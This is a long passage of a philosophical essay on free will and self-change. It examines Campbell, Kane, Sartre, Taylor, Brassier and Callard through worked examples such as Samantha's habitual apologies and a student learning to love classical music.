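Critics of libertarianism often argue that if people could depart from their characters, nobody could predict what they will do. Yet we are confident that a dog-loving friend won't kick a yapping mongrel, and we would be astonished if a man who reads only the sports pages became absorbed in Hegel. Campbell agrees with these predictions. Neither man feels any conflict between what he ought to do and what he most wants, so his character explains what he does. Campbell thinks such conflicts are fairly rare for most people.

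Even in a conflict, a person can choose only between what seems to be her duty and what she most wants to do. Samantha might apologise or refuse, but on Campbell's account her friends have no reason to expect her to do something wild. They can also estimate which she will do, because the harder an effort is, the less likely people are to make it. If a moderate drinker and a heavy drinker each think they ought to refuse another glass, most people would expect the moderate drinker to be more likely to refuse.

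On Campbell's view, therefore, character explains most of the changes people make in their lives. Hampton's banker may have felt no duty to become a clown or to remain a banker. If so, he enrolled in clown school because it was his strongest desire, without exercising free will.

### The dispute with Nowell-Smith

The philosopher P. H. Nowell-Smith criticised Campbell's theory at length in his book *Ethics*. Campbell contrasted the self with its character, so Nowell-Smith asked him to explain what the self is. If nothing in Samantha's character accounts for her effort, it is hard to see why the effort is hers rather than just something that happened inside her.

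Nowell-Smith made the difficulty more precise by asking what explains a failure of effort. Suppose Samantha apologises when she could have tried harder not to. He thought she isn't to blame if nothing explains her failure to try harder, or if circumstances beyond her control do. The only other explanation he saw was that she didn't try hard enough to try. But then one can ask why she didn't try harder to do *that*, and the same question arises again for each further answer.

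In *A Reply to Mr. Nowell-Smith*, an appendix to his lectures, Campbell accepts that nothing explains the failure but denies that this excuses her. If her decision was free, it didn't follow from anything, so anyone who insists on an explanation is assuming that determinism is true. Nowell-Smith also compared the feeling of effort to an ache or a twinge, which a person merely undergoes. Campbell answers that people may well have a tense feeling in the head while they try, but someone who asks himself "Did I try?" isn't asking about that feeling.

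In the lecture, Campbell had already distinguished two ways an act might be unintelligible. It might be impossible to infer from what came before, which is true of every free act as he understands it. Or the very idea of such an act might be meaningless, which he admits would refute him. He thinks the idea seems meaningless only to people who observe the act from outside, where they see only one state following another. Samantha knows what it is like to keep quiet while habit pulls her toward an apology. She wouldn't describe her silence as a product of the habit or as an accident. On Campbell's account, she is aware of a creative activity in which "nothing determines the act save the agent's doing of it."

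Campbell is right that nobody can fairly demand a sufficient cause from a libertarian, but one can still ask for a weaker explanation. Samantha may have valued honesty and longed for peace just as much last week, when she apologised, as she does tonight, when she refuses. Campbell can say only that she made the effort tonight and not last week. This identifies who acted, but how informative it is depends on what she is apart from her character.

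Campbell gives only a limited account of this. Like Cuypers, he distinguishes having the same character from being the same self. On his view, a man whose character changes completely after an injury is still the same self, and in principle he can deserve praise or blame for what he did in that condition. But if a self can lose its whole character and remain the same, nothing in its character makes it Samantha's self rather than her brother's. Campbell avoids one difficulty with a bare chooser, since Samantha's beliefs and desires supply both of the options she chooses between, but the difficulty returns when we ask why she chooses one over the other.

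### How much introspection can show

Nowell-Smith thought Campbell was trying to settle the whole question by introspection, but Campbell denied this. He said introspection reveals only a *belief* that no prior cause settles what one decides, and that apparently nobody can get rid of this belief while making a moral decision. He admitted that the belief might be an illusion, but he regarded it as important evidence because only the person acting can observe an activity directly. He added that if determinists had a convincing theory but couldn't explain the belief away, they would only have shown that people must deny in theory what they have to assume in practice.

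In a later article, Nowell-Smith argued that nobody can be immediately aware of being able to do something. We say that it may rain because we know how weather behaves, and we find out what people can do in much the same way. *Choices*, a lecture that defends Campbell, replies that this is true of ordinary abilities, which others can measure, but that moral effort is not one of them. A person makes the effort or doesn't, and she knows it because she is the one doing it. The lecture grants that Campbell's case fails if a self is nothing more than its states and attributes.

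Gosselin (1977), in *C. A. Campbell's Effort of Will Argument*, rejects the argument but makes an observation that helps it. When someone jumps out of the way of a bus, his decision seems to follow from his beliefs and his wish not to get hurt. So not every decision comes with the sense that one could go either way, and Campbell can reasonably ask why some do and others don't. But Gosselin also notes that, as Campbell admitted, people feel that their determined choices are their own too. Samantha's sense that the refusal was hers therefore doesn't show that it was undetermined.

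The remaining evidence is Samantha's conviction that she could have apologised. She is aware of two strong motives and of nothing that decides between them, but something may decide between them without her being aware of it. Schopenhauer's man leaving work at six was just as sure that he could walk out of the city gate. Besides, a person can hardly deliberate without treating her options as open, so Samantha would probably have the conviction whether or not it was true. Her experience is good evidence that the idea of such an act means something to her, which is what Campbell needed to answer the charge of meaninglessness, but it is much weaker evidence that she has ever performed one.

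### Kane's self-forming choices

Robert Kane spent more than four decades trying to defend a libertarian view without relying on any special kind of self. In *Free Will*, he says he soon grew disenchanted with "extra factors" such as immaterial minds and Kant's noumenal self, which is supposed to stand outside the natural order. *The complex tapestry of free will* (2019) repeats the aim of avoiding any form of agency that the sciences couldn't explain in their ordinary ways. Kane also trusted introspection much less than Campbell did. He thought anyone who relies on it alone will find free will mysterious, and that whether people have free will is partly a scientific question.

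Kane starts from what he calls ultimate responsibility. When someone's character and motives fully explain what she does, she is ultimately responsible for it only if her earlier choices helped to form them. When Martin Luther broke with the Church in Rome, he declared that he could do no other. Kane accepts that this may have been literally true, and that Luther could still be ultimately responsible, provided that his own earlier struggles had made him that way.

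Those earlier choices came from a character too, so the question arises again, much as in Galen Strawson's regress. Kane stops the regress by supposing that a few choices in a person's life have no sufficient cause or motive. He calls them self-forming actions because they help form the person's character.

Chance alone wouldn't give people choices of this kind. Kane imagines a world in which God fixes everyone's purposes but leaves it to chance whether people carry them out. A man who wants black coffee might press the wrong button and get cream. His action is undetermined, and he could have done otherwise, but he has no influence over what he wants. To form her own will, a person must be able to choose either option on purpose and for reasons. Kane concludes that self-forming choices happen when she is torn between two things she wants and settles what she wants by choosing.

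Kane's main example is a businesswoman on her way to a meeting who sees an assault in an alley. Her conscience tells her to stop and call for help, but her career matters a great deal to her and she needs to be at the meeting. In *Free Will and the Dialectic of Selfhood*, Kane (2009) says that she makes an effort to overcome the temptation to go on. If she stops, it is because this effort succeeded, and if she goes on, it is because she didn't let it succeed, since she also wanted to reach the meeting.

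He also hypothesizes that her conflict stirs up chaotic activity in her brain, making it sensitive to tiny undetermined events in its neurons. On his account, one network of neurons carries her moral reasons and another carries her ambition. Each creates noise that hinders the other, and her choice occurs when one of them reaches a threshold. Kane compares her to someone who solves a mathematical problem despite a distracting noise and deserves credit for solving it, even though the noise might have caused a failure. The businesswoman is in effect working on two problems at once, and her work on each disturbs her work on the other.

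People in her position don't notice themselves making two efforts. Kane replies that they don't notice the brain processing an object and its background separately either, though many scientists think it does. They notice only that the decision is hard and that something in them resists either choice. The reply is fair, but experience still doesn't support the claim that they make two efforts. Kane also admits that the brain may not contain the right sort of indeterminism.

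### Whether the outcome is luck

If the businesswoman's choice is undetermined, exactly the same thoughts and feelings could have led her to do the opposite. Kane illustrates the worry with Jane, who is deciding whether to spend her holiday in Hawaii or Colorado. After much thought, she prefers Hawaii. If her choice is undetermined, the same deliberation might have ended with her choosing Colorado, and she might then wonder whether she should see a neurologist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* reports a related argument by Carl Ginet, who thinks that if earlier events cause an action without determining it, whether it happens is a matter of luck. Ginet is a libertarian, and concludes that free actions have no causes at all.

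Kane answers that people are often responsible for things they might have failed to do. A husband in a rage brings his arm down on his wife's glass table, and an undetermined event in his nerves could have weakened the blow. If the table breaks, he can't excuse himself by saying that chance broke it. Kane also imagines three assassins whose chances of hitting their targets are 50, 80 and 100 per cent. All three succeed, and nobody would give the first a shorter sentence because his unsteady arm made him more likely to miss.

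However, the assassin who misses has failed, whereas the businesswoman succeeds at something whichever way she chooses, because she was trying both to help and to get to her meeting. She will have acted for reasons she had, and she will endorse the result, seeing it as her own way of resolving the conflict and not as a slip. Jane would be baffled to find herself choosing Colorado because she had already settled on Hawaii, but the businesswoman has not settled on anything until she chooses.

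This is a good answer to the charge that the choice isn't hers, but a weaker explanation of why she made that choice and not the other. The husband made one effort, and it explains why the table broke. The businesswoman's effort to help would explain her stopping, and her effort to reach the meeting would explain her going on, but neither explains why one effort succeeded and the other failed. If two women were exactly alike until the moment of choice, and then one stopped and the other walked on, we would blame only the second, even though she had tried just as hard to help up to that moment.

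Kane accepts that some arbitrariness remains. He calls a self-forming choice a "value experiment", which the person's past allows but doesn't require, and which she can justify only by how it turns out. He compares the person to a novelist who hasn't yet developed her heroine enough to know how the character will act in a crisis. Whatever the novelist decides will fit the earlier chapters and shape the later ones. The comparison shows that an arbitrary choice need not be senseless, though the novelist presumably has some reason for preferring one plot to the other.

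The objection persists despite these replies. Palmer (2025), reviewing Kane's 2024 book, still names control over undetermined actions as one of two central concerns about libertarian views. In *Agency and Persons*, Fiorello (2025) builds on Kane's theory by combining it with a narrative view of personal identity, to try to reduce a long-standing problem for libertarians. A narrative can make sense of the businesswoman's choice afterwards, but it is harder to see how it could give her more control at the time.

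On Kane's view, an act can also be the agent's own even if she doesn't endorse it. If the businesswoman walks on and is ashamed before she reaches the meeting, she doesn't approve of what she did, but she can admit that she did it on purpose, because she wanted to get there. Samantha can say the same about her lapses. She was trying both to keep the peace and to be honest, so for Kane an apology can be as much her own act as a refusal. Frankfurt would say that, once she has rejected the habit, she fails when she apologises. Kane's verdict is harsher, but closer to how people usually treat someone who knew better and gave in.

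### A further self or a divided one

Campbell and Kane describe almost the same struggle, but they disagree about what opposes the stronger desire. Campbell thinks it is a self that is more than its character, while Kane thinks it is another of the person's own motives. Kane says the businesswoman who wants to help is "the same ambitious woman who wants to go to her meeting". Her conscience is as much a part of her character as her ambition. She never acts against the whole of her character, so Kane can agree that an act comes from what the agent already is. He denies only that what she already is must determine which motive she acts on.

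Kane's view has the advantage of needing only motives we already have reason to believe in. Neither he nor Campbell can say why the effort succeeds on one evening and not on another. Campbell attributes the difference to the self, but this adds little because he can say nothing about the self that would make success more likely. Anyone who finds it redundant to explain an act by both will and character will object mainly to Campbell.

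Campbell can say more than Kane to someone whose motives are nearly all on one side. Kane's self-forming choices require powerful motives for each option, strong enough that the person wants to give both a chance. A heavy drinker may believe that he ought to stop but hardly want to at all. Campbell thinks the drinker can still make the effort, though it will be very hard. Even if giving up altogether is virtually impossible, Campbell thinks, he may be able to drink much less than he would like. Kane could say this only if the man's belief that he ought to stop came with a fairly strong wish to act on it. Campbell's answer is more hopeful, but his evidence is the drinker's own sense that he could stop, and drinkers are often wrong about that.

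Neither view helps the Samantha who cares only about peace. She has no wish to stand up for herself, so she is not torn as Kane requires. She doesn't think it wrong to take unfair blame either, so Campbell's self has no duty to side with. Nor could she use free will, as Campbell understands it, to adopt a new view of her duty. Nowell-Smith complained that Campbell had ignored the difficulty of deciding what one ought to do. *A Reply to Mr. Nowell-Smith* answered that such a decision is a conclusion from the considerations as they appear to the person deciding. On this view, Samantha cannot choose what she thinks her duty is.

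## Action without a settled self behind it: Sartre and Brassier

Campbell thought people can't choose what seems to them to be their duty, but Jean-Paul Sartre held them responsible for that too. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), he extends a person's responsibility to the entire world she lives in, because she can treat whatever happens to her as an opportunity, which she may use, miss or neglect. He didn't mean that she made the world, or even herself. Nobody chooses her parents or her body, and nobody can change what she has already done. But Sartre thought that such facts never settle what a person does next, because she always takes some stand on them.

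### The gambler and the hiker

One of Sartre's examples is a gambler who has sincerely resolved to give up. The next day he comes to the gaming table and expects his resolution to stop him. He remembers it, along with his fear of ruin and of letting his family down, but the memory doesn't hold him back. As That Which's *Sartre on Anguish* explains, he realises that nothing in yesterday's decision binds him and that he has to decide again. Sartre calls this awareness of one's own freedom anguish. Unlike fear, which concerns what the world may do to a person, anguish concerns what she may do herself.

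*The Encounter with Nothingness*, an extract from Sartre's book, describes a person as both being and not being her past and her future. The gambler is still the man who made the resolution, but not in the way a stone is grey. He can remain that man only by making the resolution again.

On Bratman's account, a resolution like this is useful because the gambler doesn't have to reopen the question at the table. Sartre's example shows that the resolution can't make him walk away, but not that it has no claim on him. If he promised his wife last night that he would stop, the promise can't make him leave either, but he still owes her something. Sartre could reply that the promise matters only to a man who goes on caring about his word, and that the gambler could stop caring. Perhaps he could, but the fact that a past resolution can't make him walk away doesn't establish this.

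Sartre didn't believe that people start afresh at every moment, though the gambler example makes it look that way. In another of his examples, a man goes hiking with friends. After several hours he finds his tiredness unbearable, throws down his pack and drops beside it. His friends are no fitter than he is and about as tired, but they keep walking. Someone tells him that he could have gone on. Sartre agrees, but asks what that would have required.

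In Sartre's example, a hiker and his friends are all tired, but only he stops. What he would have had to change to go on depends on what being tired means to him. One of his friends enjoys it as part of discovering the mountain and the road. The hiker experiences it as something to escape, and Sartre traces this to the hiker's whole way of relating to his body and to the world. Sartre called such a basic way of living a person's fundamental project. People don't deliberate about their fundamental project, because it determines what they count as a reason when they deliberate. The hiker could therefore have gone on only by changing his project.

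So Sartre recognised something very like character. The hiker's friends could probably have predicted that he would be the one to stop, just as Samantha's friends could predict her apologies. Unlike Schopenhauer, Sartre thought that a person keeps choosing her project for as long as she has it, and that she can abandon it. He called abandoning a project a conversion, and remarked that novelists had paid more attention to conversions than philosophers. One of his examples is the moment in *Crime and Punishment* when Raskolnikov, who has murdered two women, decides to give himself up.

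Sartre's reply to the argument from stable contents is thus unusual, because he can allow a person to overturn everything at once but has more trouble with piecemeal reform. He describes a man whose project is to be inferior to other people and who sets out to cure his stutter. The man may succeed with the right technique, but Sartre expects another failing to replace the stutter because the project remains. By the same reasoning, if Samantha's apologies express her whole way of being with other people, she might stop apologising and start buying her brother expensive presents instead.

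That does happen to people, but it is hard to see how to show that Sartre is wrong about it. If Samantha takes up presents, he can say her project has survived, and if she doesn't, he can say she has had a conversion. Schopenhauer's claim that character is constant had the same weakness.

Sartre is more convincing about who is responsible for the act. The hiker is responsible for stopping, and also for living in such a way that stopping seemed the only thing to do. A conversion doesn't release anyone from responsibility for what they did before it. Raskolnikov gives himself up for murders he committed under his old project, which would make no sense if the conversion had made him a new man who wasn't responsible for them.

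### Sincerity as an excuse

Sartre thought that trying to take responsibility for oneself by being sincere, in the sense of admitting what one is and living accordingly, was another way of avoiding responsibility. He imagines a man who acknowledges each of his affairs with other men but refuses to say that he is a homosexual. His friend, the "champion of sincerity", keeps urging him to admit it. The man is right that his past doesn't give him a fixed nature like a table's. But he is in bad faith, Sartre's term for a kind of self-deception, if he concludes that the affairs have nothing to do with him. The friend is right about the affairs, but he wants the man to regard himself as a thing with a fixed nature.

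Suppose Samantha says, "I'm just someone who can't stand arguments." This sounds honest, and it accurately describes her last thirty years. But it also excuses next week's apology in advance, by treating her aversion to arguments as a fixed trait like left-handedness. Sartre noticed that a confession can also help a person escape in the opposite direction. Once Samantha has announced her fault, she is the one looking at it, so she can feel that she has already risen a little above it.

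According to *‘A Perpetually Disintegrating Synthesis’* (2026), Sartre was right to see good faith as no better than bad faith, although most people would disagree. On this reading, a self is always in conflict with itself, and sincerity and good faith are attempts to end the conflict. An authentic person accepts the conflict as part of being human and acts with that understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Paul Sartre* similarly describes authenticity as choosing in a way that reveals both the facts about oneself and one's freedom to go beyond them. Korsgaard wants an agent to unify herself, but Sartre thought that anyone who completely succeeded would no longer be a person.

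This is a good account of how people hide behind their characters, but it gives Samantha very little guidance about what to do. She could go on apologising for the rest of her life and still be authentic, as long as she admitted each time that she was choosing to.

### Taylor on radical choice

If a person's project determines what she counts as a reason, she can't have had a reason for choosing it. Sartre accepted this and called the choice absurd, because all her reasons come from it. In "Responsibility for Self" (1976), Charles Taylor calls a choice made without reasons a radical choice, and argues that people's values can't come from such choices.

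Taylor takes his main example from one of Sartre's lectures. During the German occupation of France, a young man has to choose between joining the Resistance and staying with his ailing mother, who may die if he leaves. Sartre thought that no principle could settle the question, and that the young man simply had to choose. Taylor accepts that he may have to, but points out that he faces a cruel dilemma only because both claims already bind him. If his own choices had created those claims, he could end the dilemma at any moment by declaring that one of them no longer bound him. He could also choose whether to have an equally grievous dilemma about something as trivial as getting an ice cream.

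Taylor then removes the Resistance from the example. A man has an ailing mother and no rival duty, but he would like a holiday on the Riviera. He judges that he owes it to her to stay. Taylor asks how this judgement could result from a radical choice. If the man gradually realises that he ought to stay, he has come to see his obligation and has not chosen it. If he just finds himself staying, or suddenly feels that he owes it to her, he hasn't chosen the obligation either. If he compares the attractions of staying and going and picks staying, he has a preference, and he is rationalising when he calls it a duty. If he takes no account of what attracts him in either option, it is hard to see how he is choosing at all.

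Sartre also seems to rely on a value that he doesn't regard as chosen. He thinks better of someone who recognises that she is choosing than of someone who hides her choice by appealing to the supposed structure of things. Taylor observes that this is a judgement about which way of living is more honest and courageous, and Sartre's case for facing up to radical choice depends on it.

Sartre can reply to the ice cream example that a person doesn't decide on a fundamental project in one afternoon. The young man loves his mother and hates the occupation as part of a project he is already living. Within that project both claims bind him, and he can't cancel either just by announcing that he has, because that would take a conversion. But the more Sartre stresses this, the odder it becomes to call the project a choice. The young man never deliberated about it and had no reasons for it, so it looks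 very much like a character he happens to have. Sartre can still say that the young man is able to give it up, but he then has to explain how giving it up would be something the young man did rather than something that happened to him.

### Looking again

Taylor thinks a person can question her deepest values without a radical choice. He distinguishes two ways of assessing desires. Someone deciding whether to eat before or after swimming only has to work out which will be more pleasant or convenient. But people also judge some of their desires to be base, cowardly or shallow, and others to be worthy, and they don't think that wanting something very much makes it worthy. Taylor calls this strong evaluation.

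According to Taylor, these judgements put a vague sense of what matters into words, and doing so changes that sense. He imagines a man who can't stop eating cream cakes and sees his struggle as one between dignity and degradation. Someone persuades him that it is really about cholesterol and being able to climb stairs. He still wants to stop eating cakes, but his motive and his struggle are now different. His new description could be a sensible correction of an irrational shame, or it could be a mistake that misses what troubled him. Taylor's view differs from the idea that people invent their values because it allows for such mistakes.

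When a person questions her most basic terms, she has no further standard to judge them by. Taylor compares her to a philosopher who starts with a badly formed question and hopes its terms will change as he struggles with it. The person begins with cases where her present values recommend something that worries her. For example, Samantha has always thought her apologies were kind. Then she hears her small niece apologise for a vase somebody else broke, and she doesn't like it at all. If the apology was kind, she ought to be pleased, so she has to ask what she meant by kindness and whether her own apologies have been kind.

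If Samantha changes her mind after this, the change is hers, because it comes from her own deepest sense of what matters. She was also answerable for her old view, since she could have looked again at any time. Taylor doesn't think looking again is easy. Most people live with whatever terms are common in their milieu, and some of their reactions become so fixed that they feel guilty about things they have concluded are perfectly all right.

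The vase helps Samantha only if it can bother her. Frankfurt would say that she must then already have cared about something besides peace, and Taylor's account gives little reason to disagree. Taylor's account fits people whose values are richer than their words for them, which is probably most people. If Samantha cared only about peace, she might hear her niece and feel only relief that nobody was shouting. Even if she is bothered, she has to be able to tell a better description of kindness from a merely new one, and any account of changing one's values has the same problem.

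### Brassier and the improviser

For Taylor, a person changes by drawing on what is deepest in her. The philosopher Ray Brassier thinks the self is more likely to obstruct such change. He wrote his essay "Unfree Improvisation/Compulsive Freedom" for a 2013 event with the Basque noise artist Mattin at the Tramway in Glasgow. *Unfree Improvisation / Compulsive Freedom*, the event page by the organiser, Arika, asks whether freedom should mean doing what you ought instead of what you want, given how much of what people want results from conditioning.

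Brassier rejects what he calls voluntarism, the idea that a free act is the uncaused expression of a sovereign self. He thinks everything people do has causes. David Roden explains in *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom* (2019) that Brassier builds his alternative on Wilfrid Sellars's account of language. A child learns to say "red" when she sees something red, and to go from "it's red" to "it's coloured". She follows these rules long before she can state them. Later she learns to talk about language itself, and can then say what the rule is, ask whether it is a good one, and follow a different one. For Brassier, freedom is a system's ability to represent and revise the rules it follows, and it requires no break in the causal order.

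Samantha has been following a rule too, roughly that she says sorry when somebody raises his voice. She follows it without noticing, and can depart from it only by accident until she recognises it as a rule, when she becomes able to break or replace it. Brassier says that this requires only a suitable mechanism for recognising the rule, which need not involve a conscious self. He calls what submits to the rule "the anonymous agent of the act".

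Synthetic Zero's *Compulsive Freedom* (2015), a repost of an earlier piece by Roden, quotes Brassier's claim that the improviser's self is "the greatest obstacle to the emergence of the act". Musicians have a fairly ordinary version of this idea. In a discussion of both philosophers by Reznik, Radman and colleagues (2018), in *Relay Conversation The Reading Room #21*, the musician Jonathan Reus says that players from the Western concert tradition carry centuries of that tradition in their muscles and in the design of their instruments. He says they may have to get rid of themselves to play anything new, and he thinks this is why some of them refuse ever to play the same thing twice. Reus comes from folk and punk, where a group that finds a great riff wants to stay on it, and he doubts that improvising always requires losing oneself. Refusing to repeat anything can also become a habit. The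 foreword to Mattin's *Social Dissonance* (2022) complains that gestures and conventions have turned free improvisation into a recognisable genre.

### What Brassier leaves out

Roden objects that Brassier never specifies how rules operate in music, or how a player's reasoning interacts with the habits and mechanisms that move her fingers. In the earlier piece, he notes that a composer seems better placed than an improviser to do what Brassier describes, because a composer can look at a phrase, work out its pattern and change it, while an improviser can't take back what she has played. Roden also argues that improvising depends on the player being unable to represent everything she is about to do, because a being that knew all its options in advance could never surprise itself.

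Roden thinks that no rules of the kind Brassier needs govern improvisation. What musicians call rules mostly describe what listeners expect. For centuries, teachers have told composers that after a large leap the melody should step back in the other direction. Roden cites work by the music psychologist David Huron which found that melodies do tend to turn back after a leap, but only because a leap often lands near the edge of the melody's range, where most of the remaining notes lie in the direction it came from. After leaps that land near the middle, the tendency disappears. Listeners who expect a step back are right about 70 per cent of the time, so the expectation is useful, but composers don't seem to have been obeying an instruction. Jazz players learn which chords usually follow which, and they can use the same knowledge to substitute a chord that listeners don't expect.

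Brassier could accept much of this. A player can represent an expectation and decide to defeat it, just as she can with a rule, and that may be all the self-revision that music requires. But then she is not mistaken if she defeats the expectation or correct if she satisfies it. Brassier wanted freedom to involve answering to reasons that hold whatever one feels like doing. His model works better for Samantha, because she can be wrong about whether she owes her brother an apology.

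It is harder to say who is answerable for an anonymous act. Brassier compares the improviser to a covert operative, who acts on behalf of something other than herself, in this case the mechanisms that release the act. But a covert operative has to report to somebody. On Sellars's account, giving reasons is a public practice in which people hold one another to what they have said. If Samantha's brother asks why she didn't apologise, a person rather than a rule has to answer him, stand by the refusal today and accept tomorrow that she refused. Brassier can do without a sovereign self behind the act, but he still seems to need a speaker who lasts from one conversation to the next. Roden makes a related argument, that Brassier's view depends on a subject who interprets behaviour as following rules, and that Brassier can't adequately explain this subject.

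### Acts that no plan settled

Brassier's improviser becomes free through rules. Gingerich (2018), in *Freedom's Spontaneity*, instead examines acts that people value partly because no rule of theirs settled them. He calls the experience of such acts spontaneous freedom. A person has it when her action seems to come from her, although no plan, earlier decision or consciously endorsed identity, hers or anyone else's, settled it in advance. A poet, for example, often can't say where an inspired line came from. People having fun don't know what they will do next, and would enjoy themselves less if they did.

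Gingerich thinks that Korsgaard's demand for unity rules this experience out, because on her theory a successful agent's identities specify what she is to do. Korsgaard could reply that "artist" is an identity, and that its instruction to a sculptor is to create whatever she feels moved to create. Gingerich answers that an instruction so empty doesn't guide anyone. This answer seems too strong, since being a teacher doesn't specify which joke to make in class, and Korsgaard allows people to find new ways of filling a role.

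Gingerich has a better example in a sculptor who is also a punctual friend. Her work is going well, and her friends are expecting her for dinner. On Korsgaard's theory, she may be spontaneous only within the limits that her other identities allow, so she has to keep track of the time. Gingerich thinks that much of the value of the experience comes from not supervising herself in this way for a while.

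Korsgaard also argues that anyone who even asks how to live is already committed to being a unified agent. Gingerich replies that people regularly use their reason to choose activities that suspend it, such as meditation. But someone has to decide to meditate and begin, and Korsgaard could say that a unified agent did that. The example shows that a person can do without rational supervision for a time. Gingerich would need more to show that she could do without unity altogether.

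If the sculptor's reasons don't explain why she made this shape rather than another, one may wonder what makes the work hers. Gingerich thinks a person is more than the part of her that deliberates. She has one point of view, attached to one body that changes slowly, and she can identify with impulses she discovers only as they surface. He defends Korsgaard's Jeremy, who drifted from his desk to the bookshop to the bar. Jeremy has memories, a name and a driver's licence, and people can talk to him without difficulty.

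That gives other people someone to talk to, but Gingerich concedes that a spontaneous person can't make promises in Korsgaard's full sense. He imagines a surfer whose neighbour wants help painting a house on the first sunny day. The surfer can predict that he will probably feel neighbourly then, and say he will be there. Gingerich calls this a quasi-promise and thinks it is almost as good as a real one, since people who make real promises sometimes fail to turn up too. He doesn't claim to have proved that his picture of the self is better, and he thinks neither picture can fully achieve what the other offers.

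The neighbour may well get his house painted. But if the surfer wakes up and goes to the beach, he can truthfully say that he made a forecast and it turned out wrong. The neighbour wanted someone who would treat his own word as a reason to come, even when he felt like surfing. The surfer's name and licence make it easy to find him and complain, but to answer the complaint, he would have to accept that he was bound by his word that morning. The gambler has to accept the same about his resolution if he is to answer to his wife.

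## Becoming someone with new values: Callard on aspiration

The gambler made his promise, but he probably never chose to be the sort of man who cares about promises. Strawson (1994) argues in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that everyone is in this position. When someone acts for a reason, what she does depends on what she is like mentally. To be truly responsible for what she does, she must therefore be truly responsible for what she is like, which Strawson thinks requires her to have consciously chosen to be that way. But she could only have made that choice using preferences, values or ideals she already had, which Strawson calls principles of choice. To be responsible for the choice, she would have had to choose those principles too, using still earlier ones, and so on without end. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so he concludes that nobody is truly responsible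 for anything.

Strawson uses "true" responsibility to mean the kind that would at least make sense of rewarding people in heaven and punishing them in hell. He accepts that people can change themselves in certain respects, though he thinks North Americans tend to exaggerate this ability and Europeans perhaps underestimate it. But how a person tries to change, and how far she succeeds, depends on what heredity and experience have already made of her.

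Callard adapts this argument into a dilemma about a narrower question, whether someone can acquire a new value through her own rational work. If the value follows from her old ones, it isn't really new, and if it doesn't, she seems to have acquired it by luck. A person could agree with Strawson that no one can truly deserve heaven or hell and still want to resolve this dilemma. Someone who spends three years learning to love opera seems to have done something that a man who wakes up loving it after a blow to the head has not.

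### Why approving of a value is not enough

Many philosophers think people shape themselves by stepping back from their attitudes and approving or rejecting them. Callard accepts that this works for desires and habits but denies that it works for values. She imagines someone with exactly three values who asks whether the first is worth having. If that person consults all three, she assumes the answer. She could instead ask whether someone with only the other two should adopt it, but she isn't that person, so the answer doesn't tell her what to do.

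She might also ask whether her values fit together. A feminist who has never cared about political activism could conclude that, given everything else she values, she ought to care about it. This changes what she thinks she ought to value, but she still doesn't value activism. Valuing something involves feelings and motives as well as beliefs, and people don't usually start to feel something because they have judged that they should.

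The feminist could then work on herself until she does care. Callard calls this self-cultivation, and the woman who joins a gym for her health is doing the same thing. In both cases the earlier self sets the standard for the later one. The philosopher Joseph Raz compares embracing a goal to making a promise. A father may have been wrong to promise his son fireworks, which are dangerous, but the promise may now oblige him to provide them. Callard asks why the father made the promise. Either some earlier commitment explains it or he had no reason, so the dilemma comes back.

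Callard accepts that earlier selves sometimes have authority over later ones. A smoker who resolves in the morning to refuse a cigarette that evening has good reason to obey his morning self, because temptation will distort his judgement later. But someone trying to acquire a value is in the opposite position, because they think they don't yet appreciate it properly and that their later self will if all goes well.

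### Reversing the direction

Callard states the dilemma as two requirements. The continuity requirement is that the standards for either the old self or the new one must depend on the other self, since the change would otherwise be random. The novelty requirement is that the new self must have at least one value that doesn't depend on the old self's values. These conflict only if the new self has to depend on the old one, and Callard proposes that the old self depends on the new one instead. The aspirant, Callard's term for a person working to acquire a new value, measures her present efforts by the person she is trying to become. She hopes that person would approve of her, without approving of that person in advance.

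This proposal helps only if people can move beyond their current selves gradually, and not just in a single leap. Philosophers often compare the developing self to a boat that its sailors have to rebuild at sea, an image from Otto Neurath. Callard agrees that nobody can step off the boat, but points out that the sailors could gradually turn a rowing boat into a trireme without going ashore. The ship of Theseus, by contrast, keeps its design, because each rotten plank is replaced with one of the same shape. Korsgaard's giraffe, which keeps replacing its body and remains a giraffe, is more like Theseus's ship.

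### Learning to love classical music

Callard's main example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to care more about classical music. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, excerpted on Leiter Reports (2018), Callard explains why it is hard to say what the student's reason is. The student presumably doesn't yet see the value of music, which would be the obvious reason to take the class. Wanting an easy grade is a reason she would fully understand, but it would be just as good a reason to take an easy geology class.

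Callard answers that the student has a proleptic reason, one that she holds provisionally on behalf of a value she doesn't yet fully grasp. Callard's earlier paper *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) adds that someone who acts on such a reason is aware that her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it. Part of the reason appeals to the person she is now, and might be her teacher's approval or the chocolate bar she has promised herself at the end of an opera. The other part is the value of music as she will understand it if she succeeds.

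Aspiration can begin by accident, as when a concert moves someone more than she expected. She suspects there is more in the music than she can hear. She enrols in a music class, and arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she can't back out and see a film instead. During the slow movement she pinches herself to stay awake. She imitates people who love music, although they aren't imitating anyone themselves. She also relies on her teacher to tell her whether she is improving, because she can't yet judge this. Callard compares her to a child learning to ride a bicycle, who gradually replaces the helper's support with her own balance. Years later she can say that this way of appreciating music was what she was after all along, though she couldn't have described it at the time.

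She did not choose her new value at any single moment in this history. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, Thomason notes that the same is true of couples who decide to have a child. At some point they may say "let's go for it", but by then they have spent a long time watching other people's children and imagining their own, and most of the change is still to come.

### What aspiration is not

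A second student might take the same class because she wants to impress her employer's clients. *aspiration review* (2021), a reader's summary of Callard's book, describes ambition as making the most of values one already holds, for example by pursuing status or money. The ambitious student may work harder than the aspiring one, but she would have no reason to continue the class if she could impress the clients without listening to any more music.

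Self-cultivation also serves values a person already has, though it changes more of her. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard says that people can make progress by finally acting on values they have always held, or by applying those values to themselves and acquiring a desire or habit that the values require. Aspiration is different because the person lacks the value itself. The difference may not be visible from outside. On Callard's account, someone who goes to medical school for a secure income isn't aspiring, even if she later becomes devoted to her patients.

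The difference shows in the kind of help people need. A patient doesn't know how to cure herself, but she knows she wants a cure and can leave the rest to her doctor. The music student can't have her teacher appreciate music for her, and until the process is over she can't even be certain that she wants what she is working for.

The student's uncertainty is also deeper than that of a man who wants an entertaining evening but hasn't decided between a party and a quiet film. He knows he won't enjoy either with work hanging over him, so he fully understands why he should finish his work first. Callard thinks that when the student buys a bus pass to get to her class, even her reason for buying it is slightly obscure to her, because she doesn't fully know why she is taking the class.

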